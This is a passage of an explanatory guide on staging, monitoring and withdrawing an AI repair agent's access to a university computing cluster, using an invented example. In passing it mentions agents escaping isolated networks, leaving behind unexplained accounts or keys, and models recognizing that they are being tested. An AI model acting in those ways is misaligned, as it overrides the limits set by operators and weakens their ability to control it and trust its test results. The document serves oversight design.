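In this invented example, the operations team has finished 90 days of shadow operation. The agent named the wrong machine in four of its 12,600 proposals to run approved procedures. Three of those machines were storage servers, which the repair program would have rejected, and the fourth was a healthy machine running somebody's job. Of 1,800 proposals for unscripted repairs to single machines, six would have made the machine worse. None of the 630 proposals for changes to the whole cluster would have done harm.

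The team now asks for three kinds of access. A node is one of the cluster's 2,000 computers.

| | Restart and reinstall failed nodes | Temporary administrator rights on non-critical nodes | Permanent administrator rights over the whole cluster, including logs and backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, for the tested model version only | Users will lose at most 20 jobs a year and no stored data | Harm will not spread beyond the node under repair | The agent will prevent more loss than it causes |
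| Argument | A separate program holds the rights, refuses protected machines and allows at most 50 out of service | The node is empty and disconnected, the rights expire after four hours, and staff wipe the node afterwards | The agent's good record will continue |
| Evidence | One harmful proposal in 12,600 | Six bad repairs in 1,800, all confined to one node | No harmful proposals in 630 |
| Main doubt | The list of protected machines may be wrong | Some changes may survive the wipe | Nothing outside the agent limits the damage |
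| Decision | Approve in stages | Postpone | Refuse |

**Restarting and reinstalling.** At a rate of one harmful proposal in 12,600, we would expect about four lost jobs a year. The true figure could plausibly be as high as 19, using the same method as the rule of three, adjusted for one failure. Hardware faults already stop about 3,650 nodes a year, so even 19 more lost jobs would hardly be noticeable. The director can accept this risk and should sign for it by name.

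The reviewer tests the list of protected machines rather than the agent. The reviewer checks which computers' disks the rest of the cluster is using and finds two new storage servers that nobody had added to the list. The team changes the program so that it runs this check before every reinstallation and copies a node's disk before erasing it. The director then approves the request.

The director should withdraw approval if the agent reinstalls even one storage server, however well it has performed otherwise, because that would prove that the program does not enforce its limits. The director should also withdraw approval if a fixed script can repair nearly as many nodes, since the agent would then add risk for little benefit.

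**Temporary administrator rights.** The team needs to define "non-critical" because an administrator of a node where users log in could steal their passwords, even though the node does no important computing. The team therefore limits the request to empty compute nodes that network equipment has cut off from everything except the repair program.

At the error rate seen in the trial, the agent would make about 24 bad repairs a year. That is tolerable if staff wipe the node after each repair, but wiping a disk does not undo a change to the firmware. The strongest models can also break into well-defended networks, so the isolation needs a serious test. The director postpones the decision until the team can verify the firmware after each repair, and an outside tester with administrator rights on an isolated node has tried for a week to reach the rest of the cluster and failed. If the tester gets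 out, the director will say no. Waiting does little harm, because staff can set a few awkward nodes aside until they have time to repair them.

**Permanent rights over everything.** The clean record of 630 proposals is weak evidence of safety. It rules out only rates above about one harmful change in 210, which at 2,555 changes a year could still mean about 12 harmful ones a year. Direct access would save about three hours of downtime a year, so one bad change that stopped the cluster for three days while staff restored its storage would cancel 24 years of savings. The team would need 72 years without such an accident to rule out a rate of one every 24 years.

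No performance record would justify letting the agent change the logs or backups. Staff need both when everything else has gone wrong, and the agent can do its repairs without changing either. The director could reconsider whether to allow individual changes to shared systems. For example, if the cluster had 40 failures a year outside working hours instead of four, and restarting the job-assignment system fixed nearly all of them, the waits for staff would total 30 hours a year. The director could then make that restart an approved procedure, which the agent could run without an administrator's account.

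### Stages of access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased access but leave each organization to set its own tests. The invented university might use these.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Entry test | Largest permitted loss | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Draft repairs for staff to carry out | Diagnoses a year of past faults at least as well as staff did | Staff time | More than one harmful proposal in 100 |
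| Restart | Restart up to 10 nodes at once | 90 days of proposals, none of which would have got past the repair program and destroyed data; a successful rehearsal of withdrawal | The jobs on 10 nodes | Two healthy nodes restarted within 60 days |
| Reinstall | Restart or reinstall up to 50 nodes at once, after copying their disks | 60 days of restarts, with at most one healthy node restarted | The jobs on 50 nodes | Any loss of stored data, or any change to a protected machine |
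| Repair in isolation | Administer one empty, disconnected node for up to four hours | 90 days of reinstallations; verified firmware; an outside tester who could not get out | One node for a week | Any unapproved connection from that node |

The agent should return to the first stage whenever there is a new model version, a gap in the logs, or an account that nobody can explain. At every stage, it may propose changes to the whole cluster but not make them.

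The repair program and the network equipment enforce the largest permitted loss, whatever the agent does.

Entry tests should allow for some mistakes. In 60 days of restarts, the agent would take about 6,000 actions. If its true error rate were one in 12,600 actions, a test that allowed no errors would reject it 38% of the time, and one that allowed a single error would reject it 8% of the time. The team should set the number of allowed errors in advance, because it will be tempted to excuse one more when the agent is close to passing.

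Withdrawing access should be automatic and much faster than granting it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that restricts an agent's permissions as soon as unexpected behaviour appears. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* proposes returning an instrument to human control whenever its data fall outside the range where the agent's model is reliable.

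An attacker could deliberately set off an automatic trigger to take the agent out of service. That does little harm if staff can do the repairs themselves.

### Access that shrinks when its evidence no longer applies

An assurance case for an agent can quickly go out of date. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume that the system is fairly stable and that people manage its changes, whereas an agent's model, prompts and tools can change faster than anyone can revise the case by hand. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends dating each piece of evidence, linking it to a version of the system and comparing every new version with the last. But an agent may keep its existing access while staff do this work.

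*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes that software outside the agent record which evidence supports each part of the agent's access, and reduce that access when the evidence stops applying. The paper distinguishes valid evidence, which is authentic and unexpired, from applicable evidence, which concerns the system as it is now. A genuine, unexpired test result for last month's model is still valid after an update, but it may no longer apply.

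The agent's owner sets a maximum level of access, which the agent cannot raise. Within that maximum, the software works out the current level from the applicable evidence and the owner's policy. It also keeps a version number for the current level, which goes up by one whenever access changes, even if access is reduced. Each approved action carries the version number in force when the software approved it.

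On the invented cluster, a model update might arrive while an approved repair is waiting:

1. At 2:10 a.m., the agent asks to reinstall node 1,412. The software approves the request under access number 7, and the repair joins a queue while another program copies the node's disk.
2. At 2:20, the vendor replaces the model. The trial results are still genuine, but they concern the old version.
3. No remaining evidence supports the claim that the agent picks the right machine. The software reduces its access to making proposals, and the access number becomes 8.
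4. At 2:40, the disk copy finishes and the repair reaches the front of the queue. The repair program compares the two numbers, 7 and 8, and refuses to run it.
5. The request needs a new approval. Since the agent can now only propose, an administrator decides in the morning.

A system that checked permission only at 2:10 would have erased the disk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit outdated "allow" decisions like this one.

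The refusal makes sense even though the old, tested model chose this repair, because the new model would have to test the node and return it to service. The old model may also have been replaced because somebody found a fault in it, in which case its queued actions are the ones to stop. Leaving one node idle until morning does little harm, and it avoids having to work out which of these concerns applies.

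Shajari tested the idea only in a simulated trading setting. Replacing the trading agent's model reduced its access, as intended. In another test, when market conditions moved outside the range that the evidence covered, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost permission to trade live until conditions returned to normal. An unrelated change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. When Shajari presented an out-of-date approval, the software rejected it before it reached the simulated broker. Shajari gave that approval directly to the checking software, so the test did not include a real queue like the one on the cluster.

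These tests check whether the software follows its own rules. Shajari designed both the software and the scenarios, and did not compare the method with other good systems for updating permissions. The tests cannot show how well the software would protect a supercomputer.

The method also depends on somebody noticing the change. If a vendor replaced a model without announcing it, the access number would stay the same and the old approvals would still work. The method cannot correct evidence that was misleading from the start, such as a trial in which the model recognized that it was being tested. An approval could also go out of date between the final check and the action, unless the system that carries out the action performs both as a single step.

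The university could adopt the most useful part without building the whole system. The repair program could attach the model's version to each approval and take no action if the version had changed. This check would need only a small amount of ordinary code, which engineers could test thoroughly.

### Rehearsing withdrawal

Before approving access, a director should know that staff can withdraw it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing the procedures for containing a compromised agent and recovering from it. The invented university should hold a full rehearsal before the agent restarts its first node, and repeat it at least twice a year. At least one rehearsal should begin at night, without warning, and with only on-call staff.

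To shut the agent down, staff cut its connection at the network equipment. They also have to cancel its queued and scheduled actions, which could otherwise run after it is disconnected. A reasonable target is five minutes, which would allow about 18 more commands at the rate at which agents ran them on Harvard's cluster. Staff then need a list of half-finished repairs, because up to 50 nodes may be out of service with their disks partly erased.

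**Removing credentials.** Disabling the agent's account is not enough, because the agent may have created other accounts or left keys behind, as OpenAI's agents did. The university should keep a register of every account and key, and compare it with those that exist on the cluster. For the rehearsal, somebody outside the team can plant an extra account and see whether staff find it.

**Restoring data.** The backups must be on a system that the agent cannot reach, with different administrators and passwords. Staff should restore one research group's files onto spare storage, check them against the originals and record how long it took. A report that a backup succeeded does not prove that the backup is readable. The university also needs to keep some old copies. If it kept backups for only 30 days and the agent had been corrupting a dataset for 60, every copy would contain the damage.

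**Working without the agent.** Staff should run the cluster by hand for a week. If a person needs 20 minutes for each of the 35 daily faults, the repairs take nearly 12 hours a day. A university that has cut repair staff to pay for the agent may be unable to switch it off for long, whatever its policy says. The director should keep enough staff to run the cluster by hand and count their salaries as part of the agent's cost.

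If any part of the rehearsal fails, the agent should not advance to the next stage. If staff cannot shut the agent down or restore the data, it should go back to only making proposals until they can.

### Signs of a bad decision

An approval that was sensible at first can become a bad one without any accident to draw attention to the change, so the director should check for four warning signs every few months.

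An agent's permissions tend to accumulate because each new one usually solves a real problem, while nobody gets credit for removing an old one. The director can ask how many permissions the agent gained in the past year and how many it lost. If it gained 15 and lost none, the team is probably not reviewing them. Software could remove any permission the agent has not used for 90 days, and the team could ask for it back with a reason.

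Staff should know which version of the model is running and which version produced each test result. If the two differ, they need to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies. Being better on average is a weak explanation, because the new version can still be worse at one kind of repair.

A reviewer who approves every request within seconds may be working well or may have stopped reading them. To find out, the team can occasionally insert a clearly wrong request, with the repair program set to block it whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve most of these test requests, the university should send them fewer requests or stop counting their approval as a safeguard in the assurance case.

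Administrators may lose the ability to do the work themselves after an agent takes over. If ten administrators shared the invented cluster's faults, each would make about 1,280 repairs a year. With the agent making the repairs, they may see only the faults it could not fix, so they face the hardest problems with little practice. New employees may never learn the routine repairs. Staff approval of the agent's requests also becomes a weaker check, because someone who has not reinstalled a node for two years is less likely to notice that a request names the wrong one.

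One day a month without the agent would give each administrator about 42 repairs a year. That is far less practice than before, but it would let the director measure the decline in their skills. If the average repair went from 20 minutes to 40, a day's faults would take more than 23 hours of work instead of 12. The director should then give staff more of the repairs, while the university still employs people who can teach the others.
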